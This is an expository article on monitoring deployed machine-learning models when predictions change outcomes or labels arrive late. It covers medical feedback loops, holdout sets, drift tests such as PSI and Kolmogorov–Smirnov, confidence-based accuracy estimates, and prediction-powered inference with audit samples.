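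The assumptions looked weaker at the delivery company DoorDash. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 experiments and found that the effects of changes followed a different pattern over time from ordinary outcomes (p = 0.00002). A rule learned from ordinary outcomes could therefore mispredict the effect of a change. The experiments also didn't all fit a single rule. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 tests, experiments with similar early effects followed a different pattern from the rest. Hartog and colleagues therefore predict each long-term effect from the most similar past experiments, which requires a large archive of experiments.

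*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms discussed these problems. Most of them thought short-term gains rarely become long-term losses, but it happened at Facebook. The company removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

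One participant described how a valid correlation can fail once a team acts on it. Past experiments might show that people who are active on day 7 are usually also active on day 60. A team could then raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, without giving them more reason to stay until day 60. The experts agreed that companies need at least some long experiments to check their proxies. But companies usually stop an experiment early if the first results are very bad, so they have little evidence on whether a proxy that predicts long-term gains predicts long-term harm equally well.

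## Measuring accuracy when predictions change outcomes

Even observed accuracy can become a misleading proxy. Engineers usually measure it by comparing predictions with outcomes. But if people act on the predictions, the outcomes depend partly on what they do. If a hospital predicts a complication and then prevents it, it will record the prediction as wrong. The label arrives on time, but it describes a patient whom the prediction has already helped.

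*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls a prediction's effect on its own outcome *outcome performativity*. Often this effect is the reason for making the prediction, as when Wisconsin schools offer extra help to students who might not graduate. Most of the research concerns medicine, where a treatment that is prompted by a prediction and changes the predicted outcome is called an *interfering intervention*.

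### A victim of its own success

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. It correctly estimates that, without treatment, the flagged patients have a 50% risk of a complication and the others have a 5% risk. Doctors give all the flagged patients a treatment that halves their risk.

| Measure | Nobody treated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 100 flagged patients | 50 | 25 |
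| Complications among the 900 others | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged patients with a complication) | 50% | 25% |
| Negative predictive value (share of other patients without one) | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity (share of complications that the model flagged) | 53% | 36% |
| Specificity (share of patients without a complication left unflagged) | 94% | 92% |

The model still estimates untreated risk as well as before, and using it prevented 25 complications, yet three of the four accuracy measures got worse. If the treatment had prevented every complication, the positive predictive value would have been zero. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a "victim of its own success" and warns that its apparent errors may discourage clinicians from using it.

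This measurement error can harm patients when the model is retrained. A model retrained on the new records would estimate a 25% risk for patients like the first 100. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they will leave the next 100 untreated, and 50 of those will have a complication. Retraining again would return the estimate to 50%, and the cycle would repeat.

A performatively stable model would end the cycle, but patients would not necessarily get good care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, which leads to a milder treatment that keeps the risk at 30%.

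Giving the model a record of each treatment may not help either. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so an ordinary model may learn that treatment is a sign of higher risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding Medical Interventions*, point out that this can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes.

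### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

In the opposite case, a model keeps its accuracy because patients do worse. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. They start from these premises:

- Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one.
- The model divides patients into two groups, using a feature that the old policy ignored.
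- Doctors then treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" defines a model as *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before, and *harmful* if one group has worse outcomes than under the old policy.

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit. With invented numbers:

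| Tumour | Patients | Survivors if all get radiotherapy | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped patients on average. A model that is highly accurate on historical data can still be harmful, because their conditions for harm do not depend on that accuracy.

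Retraining can entrench the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, just below the hospital's cutoff of 10%. These patients therefore don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients, even if ECMO has since improved enough to save some of them.

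A change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad news. Under the premises above, its meaning depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated before | Treated now | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
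| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

A model is *calibrated* if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival should survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, but only 20% survived. A calibration check would have detected this change, which did not show up in the AUROC.

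Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated on historical data and stays calibrated after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The proof covers only one outcome, so it does not support their conclusion that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

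The result is still a useful warning because engineers normally take unchanged calibration as a sign of success, but for a model meant to save lives it suggests that the model has saved none. The proof also assumes that nothing else has changed. In a real hospital, the model's benefit could cancel out a rise in risk from another cause, and calibration would appear unchanged.

### How large the distortion could be

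Akhil Vaid and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the problem in a 2023 simulation. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that they used records of 130,000 critical-care admissions from two institutions: Mount Sinai's own hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* gives the results:

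| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at once | Each reduces the other's "effective accuracy" by 1% to 28% |

The last figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it does not measure a loss of specificity. The second scenario shows that one model can damage the data for another. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so the records understate how dangerous the early signs are.

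The study simulated the models' effects on care using data from real admissions. The ranges show what could happen if doctors and treatments behaved as assumed, not what happened at either institution.

Ansari and colleagues ran a similar test on a published model. They simulated treating patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, and varied both the probability that such a patient would be treated and the probability that the treatment would prevent a bad outcome. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell sharply, although the predictions had not changed. In separate simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made the observed sensitivity about 40% too low and the positive predictive value about 65% too low.

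Evidence from real deployments is much more limited. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*, cite studies of TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner, and the studies reported fewer deaths and less organ failure. These results are evidence that predictions can change outcomes, but they do not show how much the alerts distorted the system's measured accuracy.

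A more recent deployment also leaves it unclear whether a model's predictions lowered its measured accuracy by changing outcomes. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Its AUROC was modestly but significantly lower than in the original study, and some clinicians recorded acting on its predictions. However, clinicians used the tool in only a subset of cases, and the new study covered inpatients while the original data also included outpatients. That difference in patients could by itself explain the lower AUROC.

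### Accuracy under a stated treatment

To remove the distortion, engineers first have to decide which outcome a prediction is about. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians can schedule a follow-up appointment five days after discharge or plan no further care. The model makes a separate prediction for each option, and its positive predictive value under option *a* is

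P(Y(a) = 1 | the model predicts readmission under a)

Y(a) is 1 if the patient would be readmitted under option *a*, whichever option the clinician chooses. The negative predictive value is the corresponding probability of no readmission when the model predicts none.

Engineers can observe Y(a) only for patients who received option *a*, and those patients are not typical. Suppose the model predicts that 200 patients will be readmitted without follow-up. Half have an 80% risk and half a 60% risk, so the true positive predictive value is 70%. The model predicts no readmission for another 200 patients. Half of these have a 30% risk and half a 10% risk, so the true negative predictive value is 80%.

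If clinicians arrange follow-up for the riskier half of each group, only the patients with risks of 60% and 10% go without it. Among them, the positive predictive value appears to be 60%, which is too low, and the negative predictive value appears to be 90%, which is too high. Feng and colleagues expect bias in these directions whenever clinicians concentrate treatment on high-risk patients. The negative predictive value was unaffected in the first example only because doctors treated no unflagged patients.

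Feng and colleagues then compare three criteria for raising an alarm:

1. The average positive or negative predictive value falls below a set threshold.
2. One of these values falls below its threshold within a group chosen in advance, such as older patients.
3. The predicted risks are too extreme for any kind of patient, by more than a set tolerance. A prediction of 80% is too extreme if the true risk is 70%, and so is a prediction of 20% if the true risk is 30%.

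The average is the easiest to interpret, but it can hide a decline in one group. The third criterion is the strictest and can detect problems sooner, but an alarm may only mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

Each criterion can use observational data, in which clinicians choose the treatment, or randomised data, in which chance decides. With randomised data, engineers know each patient's chance of receiving each option and can weight patients to correct for it. A patient who received no follow-up, and had a one-in-five chance of receiving none, counts five times. With observational data, engineers have to estimate these chances and assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of each option, which is less likely when clinicians closely follow an accurate model.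 The third criterion needs no weights, but with observational data it still relies on complete records.

Feng and colleagues compared the methods in 12 simulated settings, in which patients' true risks changed suddenly after the first 500 patients. They set the false-alarm rate at 10% over 4,000 patients. A naive method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when it affected everyone, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fastest partly because the observed positive predictive value had already fallen when the model went into use. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, those using the third criterion were consistently the most likely to detect the change.

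Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients who had a follow-up, because clinicians seldom chose follow-up and randomisation produced more such cases, but it slowed detection when the change affected patients without one. For the third criterion, observational and randomised data performed about equally well, so Feng and colleagues consider observational data a reasonable choice for this model. But their simulated clinicians used only recorded information, whereas a real doctor may notice that a patient looks frail or lives alone, which the records may not include.

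In 2022, Feng and colleagues tested a simpler method, which monitors calibration only among untreated patients. This works if doctors' decisions depend only on the predicted risk and other recorded factors, or if the bias from unrecorded factors stays constant. For example, if untreated patients' risk is always ten points below that of all patients with the same score, a rise from 20% to 35% among untreated patients still means a 15-point rise overall.

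The target false-alarm rate was 10%. For a regularly retrained logistic regression, the actual rate was close to 10% when the method looked for changes in risk and 16% when it looked for changes in log-odds. For a more complex model built from decision trees, the rates were 19% and 24%, because retraining did not keep that model perfectly calibrated. Detection was also slower when doctors trusted the model too much. If they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the method had few high-risk patients left to observe, so it was slow to detect changes that mainly affected that group.

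### Withholding predictions from some patients

A hospital can avoid many of these assumptions by keeping a *holdout set*, a random group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's scores. These patients still receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk without the model, not the risk without treatment. Engineers can use these outcomes to check and retrain the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that untreated patients whose doctors did see a score are no substitute, because a low score may be why they were not treated.

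The holdout set should be neither too small nor too large. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and holds out n of them. Each held-out patient loses one unit of benefit, and each of the others loses 25/n units because the retrained model is imperfect. The total cost is

n + (25/n) · (10,000 − n)

The total cost is 2,575 units with 100 held-out patients, 975 with 500, and 2,100 with 2,000, so 500 is the best of these sizes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that when risks keep changing and the hospital keeps updating its model, the total cost can grow as slowly as the number of patients to the power of 2/3. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times the cost, compared with eight times the cost under a method that leaves a lasting error in every patient's score. They therefore argue that it is often unethical not to use a holdout set. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions,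 including that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes.

Whether it is fair to impose a loss on particular patients depends on more than the size of the total loss. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two models. SPARRA estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners consider the scores alongside many other things, and any harm from a missing score would probably be small and slow. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be justified there. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients who are already in hospital and may need life-saving treatment immediately. Chislett and colleagues think withholding its alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, even if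 the patients had consented.

Consent is also a problem in less urgent cases. Using only volunteers respects patients' autonomy, but volunteers are rarely typical of the population, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Sampling patients at random without their consent avoids this bias, but patients might lose trust if they found out. Holding out whole hospitals or districts gives neighbours the same care but makes care depend on where people live.

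Ordinary trials are justified by *equipoise*, the medical community's uncertainty about which option is better. Once a hospital knows that its model helps patients, it no longer has this justification. Chislett and colleagues note that equipoise can apply only when a model is new, so the best time to randomise is when the model is introduced. Researchers in Wales did this with a model that predicted emergency admissions. They used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which groups start using a model at randomly chosen times. Every group eventually gets the model, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison.

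The case for a holdout set, a group of patients whose scores are withheld, depends on the danger to each of those patients. It is strongest when outcomes develop slowly and the score has little influence on care. Going without a holdout set is also risky, since an outdated or badly retrained model can harm every patient who relies on it. Both risks tend to grow with the seriousness of the outcome, because withholding a score and giving a wrong one both do more harm.

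### Other ways to recover the missing outcomes

A hospital can randomise the treatment instead of the score. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that many hospitals use a fixed rule, such as calling every patient whose risk index exceeds 10. No patient above the cutoff goes without a call, so weighting cannot recover how those patients would have fared without one. If the hospital assigns the same number of calls at random for a while, its staff stay busy, and the patients who get no call provide an unbiased test of the model. However, some high-risk patients then miss a call they would otherwise have had.

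Chen and colleagues also found a way to use data from the treated patients. They use the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient with the outcome and 0.7 without it. They average the result with a second estimate, which uses the treated patients' actual outcomes and corrects for the treatment's effect. In tests on synthetic and real data, the combined method identified the better of the candidate models more reliably than using the control group alone.

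A strict cutoff can also help researchers estimate the effect of treatment, because patients just above and just below it have almost the same risk, but only those above it get the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) uses this method, called *regression discontinuity*, without withholding any scores. The estimate applies only to patients near the cutoff, and it becomes less reliable if doctors often make exceptions.

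Ansari and colleagues correct the accuracy measures directly. In the first example, treatment prevented 25 complications among 1,000 patients, or 0.025 per patient, and the model flagged a tenth of them. The corrected positive predictive value is

0.25 + 0.025 / 0.10 = 0.50

which is the true value. No patient has to go without a prediction, but the hospital needs to know how well the treatment works. If it wrongly believed that treatment prevents 60% of complications instead of half, it would calculate 62.5%. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

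Engineers can also build a model that predicts the outcome under each possible treatment, as Feng and colleagues' readmission model does. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, called *prediction under intervention*, because the model can remain correct when doctors change how often they treat. Ideally, the data come from randomised trials. Without trial data, the model depends on the same assumption that the records are complete.

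An accurate estimate of untreated risk does not show whether using the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival would be 40% with the model and 50% without it, so the trial would show the harm despite the higher AUROC. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are expensive and can take several years, and that the model may become outdated in that time as patients and treatments change.

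## Detecting decay without true outcomes

Trials, holdout sets and corrected accuracy measures depend on outcomes, which may arrive long after the predictions. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud detection and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Until the outcomes arrive, engineers have only the current inputs, the model's scores, and labelled cases from before launch.

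### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose a lender's model predicts with 90% confidence that each of 1,000 applicants in one town will repay. It makes the same predictions for 1,000 applicants with identical records in a second town, where a factory closes soon afterwards. In the first town 10% of the predictions are wrong, and in the second 40%. Until borrowers start missing payments, the lender's data on the two towns are the same, so any error rate estimated from those data is the same for both. An estimate of 10% is 30 points too low for the second town, and an estimate of 25% is off by 15 points for each.

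Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Even if engineers know exactly how inputs and outcomes were distributed at launch, P(x, y), and how inputs are distributed now, P(x), they can work out an arbitrary classifier's current accuracy only if a further assumption determines the current relation between input and outcome, P(y | x). Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, even for unlimited unlabelled data.

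The choice of assumption can determine whether a model seems to have improved or got worse. Suppose a model flags every patient whose X-ray shows a shadow. At launch, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and shadows appear in 90% of them and in 15% of the others. Later, the share of patients with shadows rises from 30% to 60%. The disease may have spread while still causing shadows as often as before. Or local doctors may now refer more patients because of their shadows, in which case a shadow still means a 60% chance of disease.

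| Situation | Patients with shadows | Missed patients | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 300 | 20 | 120 | 14% |
| The disease has spread | 600 | 60 | 60 | 12% |
| Doctors refer more patients with shadows | 600 | 11 | 240 | 25% |

The X-rays alone cannot show which explanation is right. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method designed for one kind of change gives the wrong error rate for the other.

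Solozobov tested the limit on 1.37 million Lending Club loans, using four monitors of inputs and scores. The monitors reacted strongly to altered inputs, but when Solozobov changed only the outcomes, none of their readings changed. A second paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), found the same pattern in about 590,000 transactions screened for fraud. Both results follow from the design, because none of the monitors uses outcomes, but they illustrate that several monitors can all miss the same change. Fraudsters can exploit this by changing their methods while keeping their transactions similar to everyone else's.

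### Tests for drift in the inputs

A drift test compares current inputs with a reference set, usually from before launch. Financial companies often use the *population stability index* (PSI). Engineers divide a feature's values into bins and calculate

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

where e is a bin's share of the reference data and a is its share of the current data. The index is 0 when all the shares match. By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift.

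In the earlier video example, tutorials rose from 25% to 50% of showings, which gives an index of 0.25 · ln(2) − 0.25 · ln(2/3), or 0.27. That would raise an alarm even though the ranking was as good as before. When tutorials instead lost their appeal, the index stayed at 0 even though the model now ranked the wrong kind of video first.

The index can also raise an alarm when nothing has changed. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average value of about 9/n in a batch of n cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, which is close to the alarm level, and 0.045 for 200. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches at random from an income dataset, so there was no drift. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average number of days with an alarm fell to 12.2 with 150 cases a day, 1.6 with 200 and zero with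 300.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* takes sample size into account. For a single feature, it compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each value, finds the largest gap, and checks whether chance could explain it. In Singh's experiments it was much steadier in small batches, and it detected the largest artificial shift, which changed people's ages by 20 years, on up to 90% of days. The MMD test seldom raised false alarms, but with its default settings it also almost never detected the real shifts.

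Large samples cause the opposite problem. For two samples of n cases each, the gap must exceed about 1.36 · √(2/n) to be significant at the usual 5% level. That threshold is 14 percentage points with 200 cases in each sample but only 0.2 points with a million, so the test will detect differences too small to matter.

### Drift without decay

Long-term studies show that drift often occurs without decay. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained six models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained the models on records from earlier years and tested them on records from later years, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

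Calibration changed for delirium and sepsis, but the models' *net benefit*, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, did not change significantly at the thresholds of interest. A modest decline could still have gone undetected, since sepsis affected only about 2% of patients. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also cite a hospital that had to switch off a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

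*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses a Canadian example to distinguish drift that lowers a model's performance from drift that barely affects it. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days performed almost as well on records from each later half-year. Performance fell clearly when the model was instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on groups that included older patients. Both tests involved new patients, but only the change in age made them very different from the patients in the training data.

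In other settings, drift tests have raised alarms almost regardless of harm. *McUDI* (2024) applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to two datasets from computer operations. On one, the test detected 90% of the periods in which a model got worse, but on both it also raised alarms in nearly all the other periods. The number of features that had changed didn't indicate whether a model had got worse either. In the Lending Club paper, Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every such test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

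These cases are too few and too different to give a general rate of decay. They do show that an input alarm is weak evidence of harm, so it is a better reason to collect labels than to retrain the model.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Confidence-based performance estimation* uses the model's own scores. If c is the model's confidence that a prediction is correct, then

estimated accuracy = average of c over the current cases

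For example, if a model is 95% confident in half of its predictions and 75% confident in the rest, its estimated accuracy is 85%. The same method can estimate positive predictive value by averaging the scores of only the flagged cases.

The estimate is right on average if the model is calibrated for current traffic, a condition that *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) specifies for a similar estimate. Calibration at launch is not enough. In the example of the two towns, the model's average confidence was 90% in both, but it was calibrated in the first and badly overconfident in the second.

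Solozobov calls this circular because the estimate becomes unreliable under the same conditions that make monitoring necessary. The estimates also tend to be too optimistic. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), confidence-based methods tended to underestimate the true error rate after conditions changed. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) warns that such methods may miss part of a change in performance when the relation between input and outcome shifts.

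*Importance weighting* can correct some of these errors if only the mix of inputs has changed. It gives more weight to old labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common. In the earlier example, the video model was typically off by 2 seconds for clips and 10 for tutorials. When tutorials go from a quarter of showings to half, each old tutorial record gets a weight of 2 and each clip record a weight of 2/3. The weighted average error is 6 seconds, which is correct. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most performance estimates likewise assume that the relation between input and outcome has not changed.

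*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas in a method called PAPE, which recalibrates the scores using weighted old cases and then averages them. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) summarises tests on more than 900 combinations of model and census data, in which PAPE gave the best estimates of all the methods compared. Its accuracy is not guaranteed if the relation between input and outcome changes, or if new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones.

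Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that averaging a model's confidence scores often estimated its performance better than more complex methods did on simulated data, but the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case.

Overall calibration can also hide errors in a rare class. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every prediction, and is right about 97% of the 900 patients it calls healthy and 77% of the 100 it calls ill. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which matches its confidence. If it later calls half of all patients ill, and is right as often as before within each group, its accuracy falls to 87% while its average confidence stays at 95%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates each class separately.

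Another remedy is to use outside information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measures how closely the original model agrees with the combination. This can expose the original model's confident mistakes, provided the general-purpose model does not make the same ones.

### A threshold on confidence

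Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which does not require the confidence values to be accurate probabilities. Engineers choose a threshold t on old labelled data so that

share of old cases with confidence below t = error rate on old cases

They then estimate the current error rate as the share of current cases below t. Suppose the model was wrong on 100 of 1,000 old cases, and 100 of the 1,000 had a confidence below 0.62, so t is 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below t, the estimated error rate is 18%. The old cases below t need not be the ones the model got wrong, since only the totals have to match.

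The method assumes that the same threshold still works on new data. Garg and colleagues tested this on many image and text datasets with known labels, so they could check the estimates. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the image datasets. The middle method estimates error as the share of cases on which two separately trained models disagree.

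| Change in the data | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected or artistic versions of ImageNet photos | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Artificially corrupted small pictures | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images from a benchmark of real-world shifts | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| New kinds of object within 13 known categories | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| New kinds of object within 26 known categories | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

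ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its errors became large when the data included unfamiliar kinds of object. An error of 18 points could easily hide a serious decline. Garg and colleagues adjusted another confidence-based method using labelled examples of familiar objects under various shifts, but on new kinds of object it was still off by 13.3 points on one dataset, compared with 10.2 for ATC without this adjustment.

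The paper also describes a simple case in which ATC overestimates accuracy because a useful feature takes a narrower range of values than before. If the inputs do not change, as in the two towns, the share below the threshold cannot change either.

### Disagreement between models

Several models may fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for unfamiliar cases. Their disagreement can therefore be a warning sign. Nguyen and colleagues use it in a method called D3M, which works as follows:

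1. Train the model so that its last layer yields a range of plausible predictions for each case.
2. Take a batch of cases from before launch, sample many alternative sets of predictions for it, and compare each set with the model's usual predictions.
3. Record the highest disagreement rate, then repeat this for many batches to learn what is normal.
4. Do the same for a batch of live cases, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds, say, 90% of the earlier values.

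For a batch of m cases, the recorded value is

φ = highest value, over all samples, of (number of changed predictions / m)

If the set of predictions that differs most from the usual ones does so on 9 of 50 cases, φ is 18%. That would raise an alarm if the normal limit were 16%. The method needs no labels after launch and no access to the training data, which may be private.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model's performance was known to have declined, allowing false alarms in 10% of batches without drift. The table shows how often D3M detected the decline.

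| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected small pictures | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph-node images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

An older method, Detectron, outperformed D3M in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune models during use. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, especially for heart disease, where the standard deviation with 50 cases was 33 percentage points. Its settings also need care, because too much randomness can make it detect every decline simply by raising an alarm every time.

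Disagreement between versions of the model can reveal a change when it brings in cases that the training data did not clearly settle. This method fails when all versions make the same mistake. If borrowers with familiar records suddenly stop repaying, every version will still predict repayment, and D3M will not detect the change.

### What an audit sample adds

Engineers can use a few true labels to check whether a model has decayed when unlabelled data can't show it. An *audit sample* is a randomly chosen set of live cases for which they obtain true labels. With 200 audited loans from each of the two towns, the lender would estimate an error rate of about 10% in the first, give or take 4 percentage points, and about 40% in the second, give or take 7.

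*Prediction-powered inference* combines such a sample with estimates for all the other cases. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain, the audit sample measures how wrong the estimates are, and engineers then correct for that:

corrected error = average estimate on all cases + (true error in audit − average estimate in audit)

Suppose the estimated error is 5% on 10,000 cases. In an audit sample of 200 cases, the estimate is also 5%, but the true error is 12%. The corrected error is then 5% + (12% − 5%) = 12%. With 95% confidence, the margin is

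1.96 · √(v_gap / n + v_est / N)

where n is the number of audited cases, N is the number of other cases, v_gap is the variance of the gap between truth and estimate in the audit sample, and v_est is the variance of the estimates.

If the estimate is 5% for every case, v_est is 0 and v_gap is 0.12 · 0.88 = 0.106. The margin is 4.5 percentage points, the same as with the 200 labels alone. A constant estimate does not reduce the margin, however many cases it covers, because the correction removes it.

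The gain comes from estimates that are higher for the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose an error detector assigns a 100% chance of error to 5% of cases and 0% to the rest. Its average estimate is still 5%, but its usefulness depends on whether the cases it flags are the actual errors.

| Estimate for each case | Corrected error | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every case | 12% | ±4.5 |
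| 100% for 5% of cases, all of them real errors | 12% | ±3.6 |
| 100% for 5% of cases chosen at random | 12% | ±5.4 |

The good detector narrows the margin as much as 120 extra labels would, while the random one widens it. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) likewise notes that, with a similar correction, uninformative predictions leave the estimate right on average but can make it more variable.

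Engineers can avoid this loss by multiplying the estimates by a weight. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* derives the best weight as

η = covariance of true and estimated errors / ((1 + n/N) · variance of the estimates)

The weight is close to 1 for the good detector and 0 for the random one, so the random estimates have almost no effect and the margin returns to 4.5 points. Engineers have to calculate the weight from earlier batches, because using the current batch might make the corrected estimate wrong on average.

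The audit has to be random. If a bank checks only transactions that customers complain about, the correction applies only to those transactions. Even a random audit can miss problems in a rare class. If 1% of cases belong to that class, a sample of 200 will contain about two of them. Han and colleagues show that the number of labels needed for each class grows with the square of the required precision, so halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels.

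Some labels can't be bought because the outcome hasn't happened yet. A hospital can pay a radiologist to read an X-ray today, but a lender has to wait to learn whether a new loan will default next year. And where predictions lead to treatment, the audited outcomes may already reflect that treatment.

### Why repeated checks need sequential tests

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check. If engineers run the test on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. If they instead test all the data collected so far each day, the results are less independent, but the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with every check.

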